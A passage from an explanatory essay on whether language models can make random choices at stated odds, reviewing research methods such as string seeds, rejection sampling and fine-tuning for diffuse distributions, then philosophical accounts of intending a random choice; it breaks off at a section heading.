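Remembering a secret doesn't always keep a model's answers consistent. In another game, Huang, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about a secret object, such as whether it was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5 percent of games. This rose to 21 percent when they told it the object at every step, and to 27.5 percent when they also gave it the correct rankings by size, weight and so on. They conclude that holding the secret is the main difficulty, but GPT-4o still contradicted itself in most games with this help.

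Keeping notes also wouldn't make the choice random. If GPT-4o picked its secret number the way it answers a request for a random one, it would write 7 in 97 percent of games. It would pass the number-guessing test with a sum of 1, and a player who guessed 7 first would almost always win.

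## Ways to make answers match the stated odds

When a network puts 97 percent of its probability on 7, the decoder draws a 7 almost every time. A remedy can make the network spread its probability over more answers, collect the decoder's randomness over a longer piece of text, or use randomness from outside the model.

### Asking for more randomness

The cheapest remedy is an instruction. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* describes a test on open models, using questions with two options and no correct answer. The instructions asked for as much certainty as possible or as little as possible. The test measured the entropy of the answer distribution:

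$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and highest when all answers are equally likely ($\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for two options). Several of the models raised or lowered their entropy as instructed, and did so better when the instruction was more explicit. The researchers also found a direction in the hidden state that these instructions activate. Steering along it changed the entropy with no such instruction in the prompt.

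Increasing the entropy of a model's answers is only a rough way to make them match the stated odds. A 70/30 split and a 30/70 split both have an entropy of 0.61, so a model could reach the right entropy while favoring the wrong option.

The wording of the odds also matters, but no wording works for every model. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, asked four models for a 0 or a 1 at 101 target probabilities, with 100 independent calls for each. Averaged over all the targets, a perfect generator would have a TV of about 0.03, and a model that always gave the more likely answer would have 0.25. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.25 when the prompt gave only the probability of a 1, and 0.12 with the best of the prompts that gave both probabilities. DeepSeek-V3 did best with the wording that was worst for Llama. Asking for longer reasoning, up to 500 words, didn't reliably help.

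Some odds may be hard to match with any prompt. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) used an optimizer to search for prompts that make a model's next-token probabilities match a given target. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easier to match than those in between. Many ordinary random choices may fall in the harder range, since an even choice among ten tokens has an entropy of 2.3 nats and the maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 10.8.

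An instruction adds only a few words to the prompt, but the network still has to produce the spread of answers by itself. Software can also supply variety by rewording the prompt at random. Jang and colleagues found that this spread out the answers to most of the open-ended questions they tried, while changing the punctuation had little effect.

### Supplying a random number

A model that can't produce a random number can often use one. Gu and colleagues put a random number between 0 and 1 in each prompt and asked for a choice from seven colors. In one example, Qwen3-32B got the number 0.639 and had to choose from red, green, blue, yellow, purple, pink and black. The calculation takes three steps:

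1. Number the colors from 0 (red) to 6 (black).
2. Multiply the random number by 7, which gives 4.48.
3. Drop the decimals, which leaves 4. Color 4 is purple, the fifth in the list.

Each color has a share of the range from 0 to 1, as in the decoder's own draw, and purple's share runs from 0.571 to 0.714. For a normal distribution, the model looks for the value that has a share of the distribution below it equal to the supplied number. A supplied number of 0.025 corresponds to a value 1.96 standard deviations below the mean, so with a mean of −23 and a standard deviation of 1, Qwen3-32B answered −24.96.

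Small models can't do this reliably. When choosing a digit from 0 to 9, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed the goodness-of-fit test, and those with 4 billion or more passed. On the normal distribution, only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed. The four larger models had the same p-value for the digits, 0.23, as you would expect if they all got the same random numbers and converted them correctly, which would make their answers identical.

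Size may not be enough, though. When GPT-4o had to choose from 1 to 5 with equal odds, its answer usually didn't match the random number it had made up. Unlike GPT-4o, Qwen3 writes out long reasoning before it answers, which may explain the difference.

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a pseudorandom generator and a seed, and had them work through the code in text without running it. For digits from 0 to 9, Qwen3-8B matched the program's result 97.5 percent of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 21.3 percent. Generators for normal distributions were harder because they need two random numbers, and computing the second required multiplying numbers too large for the models.

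In both methods the randomness comes from outside the model, and the written reasoning only converts it into a choice. Software has to put a new number or seed in every prompt, and that software could also pick the color itself. These methods are therefore most useful when the options aren't known in advance, for example when an agent works out its possible moves partway through a task.

### A random string as the seed

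A model can also write its own source of randomness. Misaki and Akiba (2025), in *String Seed of Thought*, proposed a prompt that tells the model to generate a random string and then manipulate it to sample from the requested odds. Here is how this could work for the seven colors, with an invented string:

1. The model writes a random string, such as k4Tz9.
2. It replaces each character with its code in ASCII, a standard numbering of characters: 107, 52, 84, 122 and 57.
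3. It adds the codes, which gives 422.
4. It divides by 7 and keeps the remainder. Since 422 is 60 × 7 + 2, the remainder is 2.
5. Color 2 is blue, so it answers "blue".

For a 70/30 split, the model could divide 422 by 10 instead and answer A for remainders 0 to 6 and B for 7 to 9. The remainder is 2, so the answer is A.

The prompt doesn't specify the rule. Misaki and Akiba examined DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and found that it mostly added the character codes when the odds were even. For uneven odds it often used a rolling hash, which multiplies each code by a different power of some number before adding, so the order of the characters also matters.

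#### Why a biased string can give a fair answer

The characters don't need to be evenly distributed. Suppose a model flips a coin by adding the codes and calling an even sum heads, but 70 percent of the characters it writes have odd codes. With one character, the coin lands heads 30 percent of the time. With two, the sum is even if both codes are odd (49 percent) or both are even (9 percent), so the coin lands heads 58 percent of the time. With five, it lands heads 49.5 percent of the time.

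Misaki and Akiba prove a general version for strings whose characters are independent of each other. If there are $M$ options, with $M$ a prime number, then

$$TV \le \frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

Here $n$ is the length of the string and $d_i$ is the TV between an even spread and the remainders that character $i$ would give by itself. In the coin example, $d_i$ is 0.2, so each extra character multiplies the limit by 0.4. For seven colors and 16 characters, even a $d_i$ of 0.4 would keep the TV to at most 0.034. If $d_i$ is above 0.5, each extra character makes the limit larger, and the formula gives no useful guarantee. Measuring the TV from a finite number of answers also adds sampling error.

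#### Results

Misaki and Akiba tested five models with 100 calls per task, and repeated each test ten times. They scored the answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which, like TV, is 0 when two distributions are identical. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000. In the nine-way task, one option had a probability of 36 percent and the other eight had 8 percent each.

| Model | 30/70 coin, plain request | 30/70 coin, string seed | Nine-way, plain request | Nine-way, string seed |
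|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| o4-mini | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| Ordinary software | 1.9 | 1.9 | 13.7 | 13.7 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-4o scored 117.3 on the coin in all ten repetitions. A model gets exactly that score by always answering tails, so GPT-4o must have answered tails 1,000 times in a row. With a string seed, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which both write long reasoning, did nearly as well as ordinary software. On a fair coin there was less to fix, and QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the string than without it, though the difference could be chance.

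Further tests on DeepSeek-R1 used between 2 and 64 options. String seeds matched the stated odds better than higher temperatures, example answers in the prompt or a set of 50 paraphrased prompts. The model also played rock paper scissors against ten programs built to exploit patterns, which could see the full history of moves while the model could not. With string seeds, the model's average score stayed near zero, but it lost when it chose freely.

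#### Favorite seeds

These results can be reconciled with Gu and colleagues' finding that models asked to make up a seed favor certain seeds, because the seeds differ in how much randomness they contain. A fixed rule always turns the same seed into the same answer, so it can't add randomness. If a model starts from 1234 in 80 percent of its calls, at least 80 percent of its answers will be the same, however good the generator is. A short number takes only a few random draws from the decoder to produce, while a 16-character string takes more, and adding up the character codes combines them all.

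This method works only if the strings differ from call to call. In Irregular's password test, Claude wrote the same password 18 times out of 50. If those passwords were used as seeds, at least 36 percent of the answers would be identical. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with the same eight characters when it used the method.

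Guo and colleagues also had six models write 1,000 strings of 16 characters each, allowing any of 95 characters. Every model strongly favored some characters, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95. Guo and colleagues conclude that any method that uses such strings directly as seeds inherits the bias. That goes too far, because adding up many characters removes much of the unevenness in each one. Repeated strings are a more serious problem, because no rule for turning strings into answers can undo the repetition.

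A model can also leave much of a string's randomness unused. Misaki and Akiba report that QwQ-32B's strings kept starting with similar characters and that the model used only the first character. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the arithmetic wrong.

The randomness in a string seed comes from the decoder, which draws each character from the network's probabilities. The model's written reasoning then turns the string into one answer. At temperature 0, independent calls would produce the same string and therefore the same answer, apart from rounding differences. Misaki and Akiba found that longer reasoning produced more complex strings even at temperature 0, but in that test the model wrote 100 strings in sequence, which doesn't make separate calls differ. The method's drawback is the extra text, since the model has to write a string and do the arithmetic for every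 choice.

### Comparing two strings

Guo and colleagues propose a method, Dual-Seed Comparison, that uses two strings and fixes every step of the calculation:

1. The model writes two strings of 16 characters and shuffles each one.
2. It compares them position by position and writes 1 if the character from the first string has the higher code, and 0 otherwise.
3. It reads the 16 ones and zeros as a binary number.
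4. It divides by $2^{16}$, or 65,536, to get a number from 0 up to but not including 1.
5. It converts that number to an answer, in the same way as a supplied random number.

Suppose the model compares two four-character strings, k4Tz and Q9a#. Their character codes are 107, 52, 84, 122 and 81, 57, 97, 35. Writing 1 where the first string's code is larger and 0 where it is smaller gives 1001, which is 9 in binary. Dividing 9 by 16 gives 0.5625, and multiplying that by 7 gives 3.94. This rounds down to 3, so the color is number 3, yellow.

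The comparison cancels out favorite characters. If a model loves the letter K, K is as likely to turn up in one string as in the other. When the two characters are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance of a 1 is

$$\frac{1 - P(\text{tie})}{2}$$

A tie counts as 0, so ties push the result slightly toward low numbers. A model that used 29 characters equally often would tie 3.4 percent of the time, and 48.3 percent of positions would be 1.

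Guo and colleagues tested five models on five continuous distributions, with 200 independent calls per test and five repetitions. They scored the answers with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. At each possible value, it compares the share of answers at or below that value with the share there should be, and reports the largest gap. A perfect generator would average about 0.06 with 200 answers. These are the results for a decimal spread evenly between 0 and 1:

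| Model | Plain request | String seed | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

The two-string method had the lowest error in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. The comparison with string seeds is somewhat unfair, as Guo and colleagues partly acknowledge. Misaki and Akiba designed string seeds for choices from a list, and their prompt lets the model invent the rule, while the two-string prompt spells out each step. Scores above 0.096 are too high to attribute to chance at the usual 5 percent level. Qwen3.5-27B's average was below that threshold on all five distributions, but Claude's and MiniMax's were not below it on any of them.

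Most of the remaining error comes from the strings. In 20 of the 25 combinations, the steps after the comparison changed the score by at most 0.02, and replacing the model's strings with strings generated by ordinary software reduced the error further. The two strings aren't really independent, because the model writes the second with the first in its input. If many calls produce the same pair, many will also give the same answer.

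A simplified version of the method spread the correct answers to quiz questions more evenly across the answer letters. When Guo and colleagues only asked for an even spread, Qwen3.5-9B put the correct answer at C in 63.9 percent of 1,000 medical questions. With a string seed, that fell to 37.6 percent. With two strings, each of the four letters held the correct answer in 24.1 to 26.2 percent of questions. In descriptions of people in coats, the same method brought the gender split close to its target, but 29.7 percent of the people were Hispanic when the target was 20 percent.

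As before, the randomness comes from the decoder and the model has to write extra text, but this method involves more arithmetic, so the model has more chances to make a mistake. Guo and colleagues warn against using the method for passwords, keys or anything involving money, because someone who knows the model and the prompt may be able to predict the model's strings.

### Accepting or rejecting a proposal

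Rejection sampling is a standard technique for turning random draws from one distribution into draws from another. Xiao and colleagues put it into words for a language model, and call the result verbalized rejection sampling. For the 70/30 split, it works like this:

1. Software flips a fair coin to propose A or B.
2. The prompt gives the model the requested odds, the coin's odds and the proposed answer, and asks whether to accept it.
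3. The model reasons about it and replies T (accept) or F (reject).
4. If it rejects, software proposes again in a new call. The first accepted proposal is the answer.

A proposal $x$ should be accepted with probability

$$A(x) = \frac{P(x)}{M\,Q(x)}$$

where $P$ is the requested distribution, $Q$ is the proposal distribution and $M$ is the largest value of $P(x)/Q(x)$. For the 70/30 split, $M$ is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4. The model should always accept A, since 0.7/(1.4 × 0.5) = 1, and accept B with probability 0.3/(1.4 × 0.5), or about 43 percent. Out of 100 proposals, about 50 are A and 50 are B. The model keeps all the As and about 21 of the Bs, which makes 70 percent A.

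The model still has to choose at random whether to accept B, and models are bad at random choices. But the fair coin supplies some of the randomness, so the model's error has less effect on the answer. If the model accepted B 60 percent of the time instead of 43, 100 flips would leave about 50 As and 30 Bs, and the final share of A would be 62.5 percent instead of 70. An error of 17 points in the decision would become an error of 7.5 points in the answer.

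Even a model that always chose the likelier verdict would have an average TV of about 0.14 over all 101 targets, compared with 0.25 if it always gave the likelier answer. It would do no better on the 70/30 split, because it would reject every B.

In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-70B's average TV fell from 0.20 with plain requests to 0.06, averaged over four wordings. Most of the four models' scores fell by more than half.

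Part of the gain came from the prompt. Xiao and colleagues removed the coin by always proposing a 1, and adjusted the odds in the prompt so that the correct chance of accepting it covered the same 101 values. Llama's average TV was 0.12, still better than with a plain request. Its reasoning often left out $M$, so it calculated the wrong chance. Telling it to include $M$ fixed the calculation but raised the TV to 0.18, almost as bad as with a plain request. With the coin restored, the same correction raised the TV only from 0.06 to 0.07. They conclude that the coin and the accept-or-reject procedure are the main reason the method works.

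The randomness comes partly from outside software and partly from the decoder's draws during the reasoning and the verdict. With a fair coin as the proposal, $M$ is never more than 2, so an answer takes at most two calls on average. With more options, $M$ can be larger. As with a supplied random number, software that can flip a fair coin could make the whole choice itself.

### Running code

Many chat assistants can write a program to make the choice and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the company's servers. This doesn't always produce the stated odds, even though ordinary random number generators are nearly perfect. Gu and colleagues gave Gemini models a sandbox and told them they could use code for sampling. The models wrote much the same Python program in each call, using the standard function for a random whole number. The answers were still uneven, and the sandbox seemed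 to keep returning the same results.

Gu and colleagues suspect that each new sandbox started its generator from the same seed. A generator normally produces varied numbers because it continues from where it left off, but a new sandbox restarts it, so with a fixed seed the first number is always the same. The number in the color example, 0.6394267984578837, is the first one Python's generator returns whenever its seed is 42. If every sandbox started from 42 and picked a color with that number, the answer would be purple every time, even though the program contains no mistake.

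A model that writes a seed into its program, as programmers often do to make results repeatable, has the same problem as one that makes up a seed in text. Adding an instruction to seed the generator from the current time fixed this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which followed it consistently, but Gemini 2.5 models sometimes left out that line of code. Seeding from the clock can also fail when many calls run at almost the same moment, because they may get the same seed.

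If the code works, an outside tool supplies all the randomness, and the model only has to write the program and report the result. But every choice requires writing a program and running it in a sandbox. Gu and colleagues recommend a simpler tool, a sampler that the model can call and that keeps its state between calls.

### Training a wider answer distribution

All the methods so far leave the weights alone. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* describes a way to change them so that a model spreads its probability when it answers directly. The training minimizes

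$$L = -\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)$$

where $p^*(y)$ is the requested probability of answer $y$ and $p(y)$ is the model's. For an even choice from 1 to 10, a model that gives 7 a 97 percent chance and splits the rest evenly has a loss of about 5.1. An even spread has the lowest possible loss, 2.3.

Ordinary fine-tuning with the single example reply "7" would reward the opposite, giving the model that favors 7 a loss of only 0.03.

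The researchers trained three instruction-tuned models on random numbers from 1 to 10. The entropy of a perfectly even spread would be 2.30.

| Model | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 1.16 | 2.28 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1.07 | 2.29 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.88 | 2.30 |

Without training, these models would have needed a temperature above 10 to get the same entropy. The training adjusted a set of added weights that made up less than 0.1 percent of the total.

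The effect carried over to requests the models hadn't trained on. After Llama-2 trained on the ranges 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, its choices from 1 to 45 were also spread almost evenly. In another test, the researchers trained models on five of six kinds of request, such as first names, fruits and dates, and tested them on the sixth. Entropy rose in every case, though for fruits and African countries it rose much less than when the training included them.

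The method needs a target distribution, which is easy to write down for numbers but not for names. For first names, the researchers used 200 names drawn from US birth records. With the method, Llama-2 gave 490 different names in 1,000 tries, up from 129, and most of the 490 weren't among the 200. Drawing 1,000 names from the birth records themselves would give 714 different names.

Later work at Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, trained models to follow many different distributions and compared two kinds of training target. Soft targets give the model the whole distribution, as in the formula above. Hard targets give it single answers drawn from the distribution, which takes more training steps (1,988 instead of 189) because each answer carries less information. Both kinds greatly reduced the error on six families of distributions left out of training, and on new settings for the families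 used in training. Hard targets did better on the new settings, while soft targets were occasionally slightly better on the new families.

A forum post on this work, *Training Language Models for Controlled Stochasticity*, argues that better formatting doesn't fully explain the improvement, because some models that already gave almost no invalid answers still improved a lot. It concludes that the models learned to sample from distributions they already knew about. The success of hard targets also supports the idea that ordinary tuning narrows a model's choices through its examples. The examples here were also single answers, but they varied in the right proportions.

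Preference training doesn't seem to be enough. In *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, Jiang, Keleg and colleagues asked models for text about people in various occupations and compared the gender, race and sentiment of the results with a desired distribution. Neither prompting nor DPO, a form of preference training, controlled the proportions reliably, so they trained the models to reduce the distance between the two distributions instead.

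A model trained to match the stated odds gets its randomness from ordinary sampling and needs no extra reasoning or tools to answer. Training it requires choosing the target distributions and being able to change the weights. People who use a closed model through its app usually can't do that, so their practical choices are code, a supplied random number or a longer prompt.

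## What it takes to intend a random choice

Someone who wants to pick a raffle winner fairly usually draws slips of paper from a hat, just as software can give a model a random number. For smaller matters, people often just name a number. Suppose the organizer of an office raffle asks a colleague for a number from 1 to 10, and he says "I'll pick at random" and answers 7. He is sincere, but people asked for a number say 7 much more often than a fair draw would produce it. He may have intended to give each number an equal chance and failed, or he may have done just what he intended. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something on purpose, have worked on most of what is needed to tell these two cases apart.

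### Three meanings of "I'll choose randomly"

Someone who says they will choose at random can mean that they will use a process that gives each option a set chance, that they will take an option without having a reason to prefer it, or that they will give an answer that looks random to the listener.

| What the colleague means | What would make it true | Does his 7 make it true? |
|---|---|---|
| I'll use a chance process | Every number had the same chance of being his answer | Probably not, unless his head works like a fair die |
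| I'll pick without a reason | He had no reason to prefer 7 to the other numbers | Yes, if 7 just came to mind |
| I'll give an answer that looks random | The organizer finds 7 arbitrary | Usually |

A single answer is weak evidence of how it was chosen. A fair ten-sided die lands on 7 a tenth of the time, and about 28 percent of people asked for a number from 0 to 9 say 7. One 7 therefore favors ordinary human habit over a fair draw by less than three to one.

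The three meanings can also conflict. If the colleague rejects 5 as too obvious and 10 as too neat, and says 7 because it looks random, he has picked it for a reason. Someone who rolls a die and gets a 1 has used chance, but a listener may think the answer looks deliberate.

### Picking and choosing

"Picking and Choosing" (1977), by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, gave picking its standard definition. As the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Picking vs. Choosing*, people choose among options when what they take is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", and they pick when they are indifferent. A typical case, from a review of Ullmann-Margalit's essays in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, is a supermarket shelf of indistinguishable cereal boxes. The shopper has a reason to take a box but no reason to take one over another, so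 she can intend to take a box before she intends to take any particular one.

In *Random Choices*, Cahn (1977) argues that people make random choices all the time, without difficulty, and that these are plainly actions. He is replying to the philosopher P. H. Nowell-Smith, who had grouped random occurrences with miracles and freaks of nature and denied that they were actions. One of Cahn's examples is being asked to choose a number from 1 to 10. In another, a party guest takes an apple from a bowl, and when the host asks why he took that one, he can only say that he just picked one.

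Cahn also says that no evidence supports the idea that someone's choice of one number over another has an explanation. Numbers are a poor example for this claim. A year earlier, Psotka and Kubovy had shown that rewording the question changes how many people say 7. Their results can't explain one person's answer, but they show that something other than pure chance affects it. Stone (2014), in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, starts from the view that all human behavior has causes and that most of these causes are reasons. He distinguishes four ways of making a decision that reasons don't settle: picking, randomizing, deferring and judging. Separating picking from randomizing makes sense, because a person can pick without a reason and still be very likely to pick 7.

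Even a fair lottery requires someone to pick at some stage. In a Tanner Lecture, Jon Elster considers a divorcing couple who settle custody of their children with a coin flip. Before the flip, someone has to decide which parent gets heads. A second coin could settle that, but then someone would have to match its sides to the two parents.

That pick can be as biased as you like without making the lottery unfair. Suppose the person who assigns the sides gives heads to the mother with probability $q$. If the coin is fair and lands independently of the assignment, her chance of winning is

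$$q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

whatever $q$ is. People who can't choose evenly in their heads can therefore still carry out an intention to choose evenly, if they use a coin.

### Reasons to randomize

Someone who is only picking doesn't care which option comes up, so he has no need of a coin. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, asks when an agent has a reason to want one. The usual answer in decision theory is never, except perhaps to break ties. If $\delta(a)$ is the chance that a random device gives to action $a$, and $EU(a)$ is the expected value of that action, then the expected value of using the device is

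$$EU(\delta) = \sum_a \delta(a)\,EU(a) \le \max_a EU(a)$$

The expected value of a random choice is an average of the values of the separate actions, so it can't be higher than the value of the best action. If you think your opponent in rock paper scissors is slightly more likely to play rock, always playing paper is better than any random mixture.

The argument assumes that the random device affects only which action you take. The argument fails if an opponent learns your odds before moving, as the attacker did in Gu and colleagues' server game. It also assumes that you have probabilities for everything and can act on them. Icard finds two reasons to randomize when you can't.

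One reason to choose at random is lack of time. A soccer player taking a penalty kick has no time to out-think the goalkeeper, and choosing randomly between left and right guarantees an even chance of kicking the opposite way from the goalkeeper's dive. Icard says you should randomize if the best option you can find before you must act involves randomizing.

The other is limited memory, and it applies even to an agent with unlimited time to think. Icard imagines a driver who will pass 35 stop signs, each with a 10 percent chance that a patrol officer is watching. A ticket costs 20 units, so skipping a stop costs 2 on average. Stopping $K$ times costs $1.1^K$ in wear on the car, so each stop costs more than the one before. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip 3, for an expected cost of about 27.1.

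A driver who can't remember earlier signs can't count them up to three. Always stopping gives a loss of 28.1, and always skipping gives a loss of 70. Skipping each sign with a probability of 10 percent gives an average loss of 27.4, which is almost as low as the loss from counting.

The raffle organizer chooses at random for a different reason, fairness. Icard mentions that people often see random decisions as fairer because the outcome doesn't depend on anyone's motives, but he mostly discusses randomizing as a way to get better results. Zollman (2020) is more doubtful, concluding in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* that choosing at random is hard to justify without accepting some difficult consequences.

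### Intending what you may not manage

If the colleague means that he will give each number an equal chance, and he has to choose in his head, he may be promising something he can't do. Whether he can still intend it depends partly on whether intending to do something requires believing that you will. Some philosophers hold that an intention is a kind of belief. Clark, in *Intentions, Intending, and Belief*, attributes this view to David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, and defends a weaker one, that an intention isn't a belief but always comes with one. Paul Grice held that, strictly speaking, you intend to do something only if you are sure that you will do it.

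Davidson argues against such views in his 1978 essay "Intending", reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He describes pressing hard on a page to make ten legible copies, with carbon paper between the sheets to transfer the writing. He isn't confident that the writing is getting through to all ten, but he says that if it is, he is certainly making ten legible copies intentionally. He also gives the example of a man who writes a will to provide for his children and may doubt until he dies that it will work.

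Davidson admits that these cases don't prove his point about intentions for the future, because both people are already acting. He finds it hard to believe that the point wouldn't carry over, and adds an argument about reasons. A sailor who sees a squall coming has a reason to reef the mainsail, which is to keep the boat from capsizing. That reason is not by itself evidence that he will reef it. Since the reasons for intending something differ from the reasons for believing it will happen, Davidson concludes that an intention can't be a belief. This argument works against Velleman and Setiya. Clark agrees that intentions and beliefs are different, so Davidson needs the carbon copy case to argue against him.

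Grice gives the example of a man who says he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thinks the man should have said that he intends to go if he isn't in prison. Davidson replies that there would be no end to such conditions, since the man also won't go if he changes his mind or something else stops him. Davidson finds "I intend to be there, but I may not be" puzzling but not contradictory.

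Davidson does accept a limit. If people are reasonably sure that something will stop them, this may "baffle" the intention. That gives different results for colleagues who know different amounts about how people choose numbers:

- One believes that he can choose evenly in his head. He can intend to do so on any of these views, though he is wrong about his ability.
- One has read that people say 7 too often and doubts that he will do better. Davidson would let him intend an even choice, and Grice wouldn't.
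- One is sure that any number he thinks of will be biased. Even Davidson might say that he can't intend to choose evenly in his head. He can still intend to roll a die.

A belief requirement is therefore easiest to meet for the person who knows least about the task.

The carbon-copy case differs from the raffle. The writer has some control over the result, because pressing harder makes the copies more legible. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hoping to win has almost no control, and if he wins, he hasn't won intentionally. The colleague would need to do something that makes his odds more even, and it isn't clear that he can. The writer can also check the copies, while nobody can tell from a single 7 whether the odds behind it were even.

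How well people can randomize also depends on the situation. Icard describes a 1992 study by Rapoport and Budescu in which people played a competitive game for money and produced sequences that passed fairly strict tests of randomness. In most earlier experiments, researchers simply asked people for random sequences, and the sequences had obvious patterns.

Pigeons can also learn to behave randomly. In a 1993 study by Machado that Icard also describes, pigeons got food for pressing left and right keys so that every short sequence came up equally often. When the sequences were two presses long, the birds learned the perfect solution of repeating left, left, right, right. For three presses, the shortest perfect solution repeats every eight presses, and no pigeon found it. Instead, almost all of them ended up pressing in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from chance. Food rewards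 alone were enough to produce this behavior, so random behavior is weak evidence of an intention to be random.

### Intentions as plans

In the same essay, Davidson identifies an intention with an unconditional judgment, based on what the person now believes, that an action is desirable outright and not just in some respect. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected in 1985 that this makes an intention the end of a person's reasoning, with no further part in it. In Bratman's theory, intentions are parts of plans. An intention settles what to do, so the person can stop deliberating and work out how to do it. It also rules out conflicting options and normally stays in place unless the person has a reason to reconsider.

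Picking is a problem for Davidson's account. In one of Bratman's examples, someone could stop at either of two bookstores on the way home and judges them equally attractive, yet he can form an intention to go to one of them. The intention must therefore add something to the judgment. The colleague is in the same position with ten numbers that seem equally good to him.

Bratman's belief requirement for intention is weaker than Grice's. He thinks it is irrational to intend to do something you believe you won't do, but that you can intend to do something without believing you will.

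Suppose the raffle organizer decides at breakfast to draw the winner at random that evening. On Bratman's account, her intention should affect what she does all day. She writes the names on slips of paper, looks for a hat, and refuses to promise the prize to a friend who asks for it. The colleague names his number a second after saying "I'll pick at random", so there is no time for a plan to affect what he does. His words might express an intention or just fill the pause before an answer, as "let me see" does. To tell which, you'd need to know what he would have done under other conditions.

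### Four tests and their problems

These accounts suggest four things to look for in someone who says "I'll choose randomly" and means a chance process:

1. **A guiding state.** Something in the person before the answer shapes how the answer comes about.
2. **Sensitivity to the request.** When the request changes, the pattern of answers changes to match.
3. **Correction.** When the person learns that the answers have missed the requested odds, he tries to fix them.
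4. **Suitable means.** With time and a die available, he uses the die or something that works as well.

A state can cause an answer without guiding it. *Davidson on Pure Intending* discusses Davidson's requirement that a person's attitudes cause the action "in the right way", and his admission that he can't say what the right way is. If the colleague is so anxious to be random that he panics and blurts out the number on a poster, his wish to be random has caused the answer, but he hasn't carried out an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also disagree more fundamentally, about whether to explain intentional action by a mental state at all. In 1963 Davidson held that talk of the intention behind an action doesn't refer to any state, but he later treated intending as the basic notion. If the colleague is only picking, no state will favor 7 in particular,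 so the most anyone could find is a state that led him to pick.

Even things that intend nothing can be sensitive, as a thermostat is to a new setting. People's answers also respond to the wrong features of a request, as when mentioning 7 makes them less likely to say it. The test is hard to run properly on people because they remember their earlier answers, so nobody can ask the colleague the same question a hundred times as if it were new.

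Correcting someone's random choices takes a long record of draws, because a single 7 isn't a mistake. Suppose the colleague has said 7 in 40 of 100 draws and the organizer shows him the count. If he never says 7 again, he has accepted the correction, but his odds are still wrong, because 7 now has no chance. He might also change his answers just to please her, or he might give up. Giving up wouldn't show that he had been insincere. Davidson compares an intention to "an interim report" based on what a person currently believes, and someone who learns that he can't choose evenly has a good reason to stop trying. A person who only wanted to look random would respond to different news, and would switch to 4 on hearing that everyone says 7.

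Using a die is better evidence than the others, because it shows that the person cares about the odds and knows how to get them. But someone can intend a random choice without using a die, because it may be too much trouble or, as for a penalty taker, unavailable. Icard also cites research showing that people are reluctant to leave serious moral decisions to a chance device even when they judge the options equal, so someone may refuse to flip a coin for reasons unrelated to the odds. And a child who rolls a die because a parent said to may have no intention about the odds.

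The hardest case for this test is a person who thinks he can choose as evenly in his head as with a die. He is wrong about himself, but he may still intend an even choice, because he believes his method will produce one. The organizer could check by telling him how often people say 7 and putting a die on the table. If he still answers from his head, he probably didn't mean to give each number an equal chance, though he may well have meant to pick one without a reason.

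## Who would be doing the intending

It's obvious who is speaking when the colleague in the raffle says "I'll pick at random", but less so when a chat assistant writes "I'll choose randomly" and then "7". The speaker could be the network, which turns the text so far into probabilities; the assistant character that the text presents as "I"; or the whole system of network, decoder and tools, such as a sandbox for running code. The four tests of an intention to use chance (a guiding state, sensitivity to the request, correction and suitable means) give different results for each.

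### The network

The network has states that carry a request through to the answer. When Huang and Liu copied Qwen3-4B's whole hidden state at one layer from one prompt into another, the second prompt's answer distribution moved about two fifths of the way toward the first's. But a state that leaves most of the probability on one number isn't steering the answer toward equal odds.

The network's answers also depend partly on the request. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o always to answer 5, it always did. When they moved the 70 percent from A to B, its single answer moved from A to B as well. GPT-4o's answer therefore depends on which option the odds favor, but not on how strongly they favor it.

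The network does worse at correcting errors. Its weights don't change between calls, so a correction can reach it only through the prompt, and naming the bias there didn't help GPT-4o. Further training can even out the answers, but then the researchers, not the network, have noticed the error and chosen the remedy.

The network can't make a random draw itself. It can only spread its probability evenly over the options, and tuned models rarely do. So if the network is the speaker, "I'll choose randomly" misdescribes what comes next, and there is little sign that the network is trying to choose randomly and failing.

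### The character

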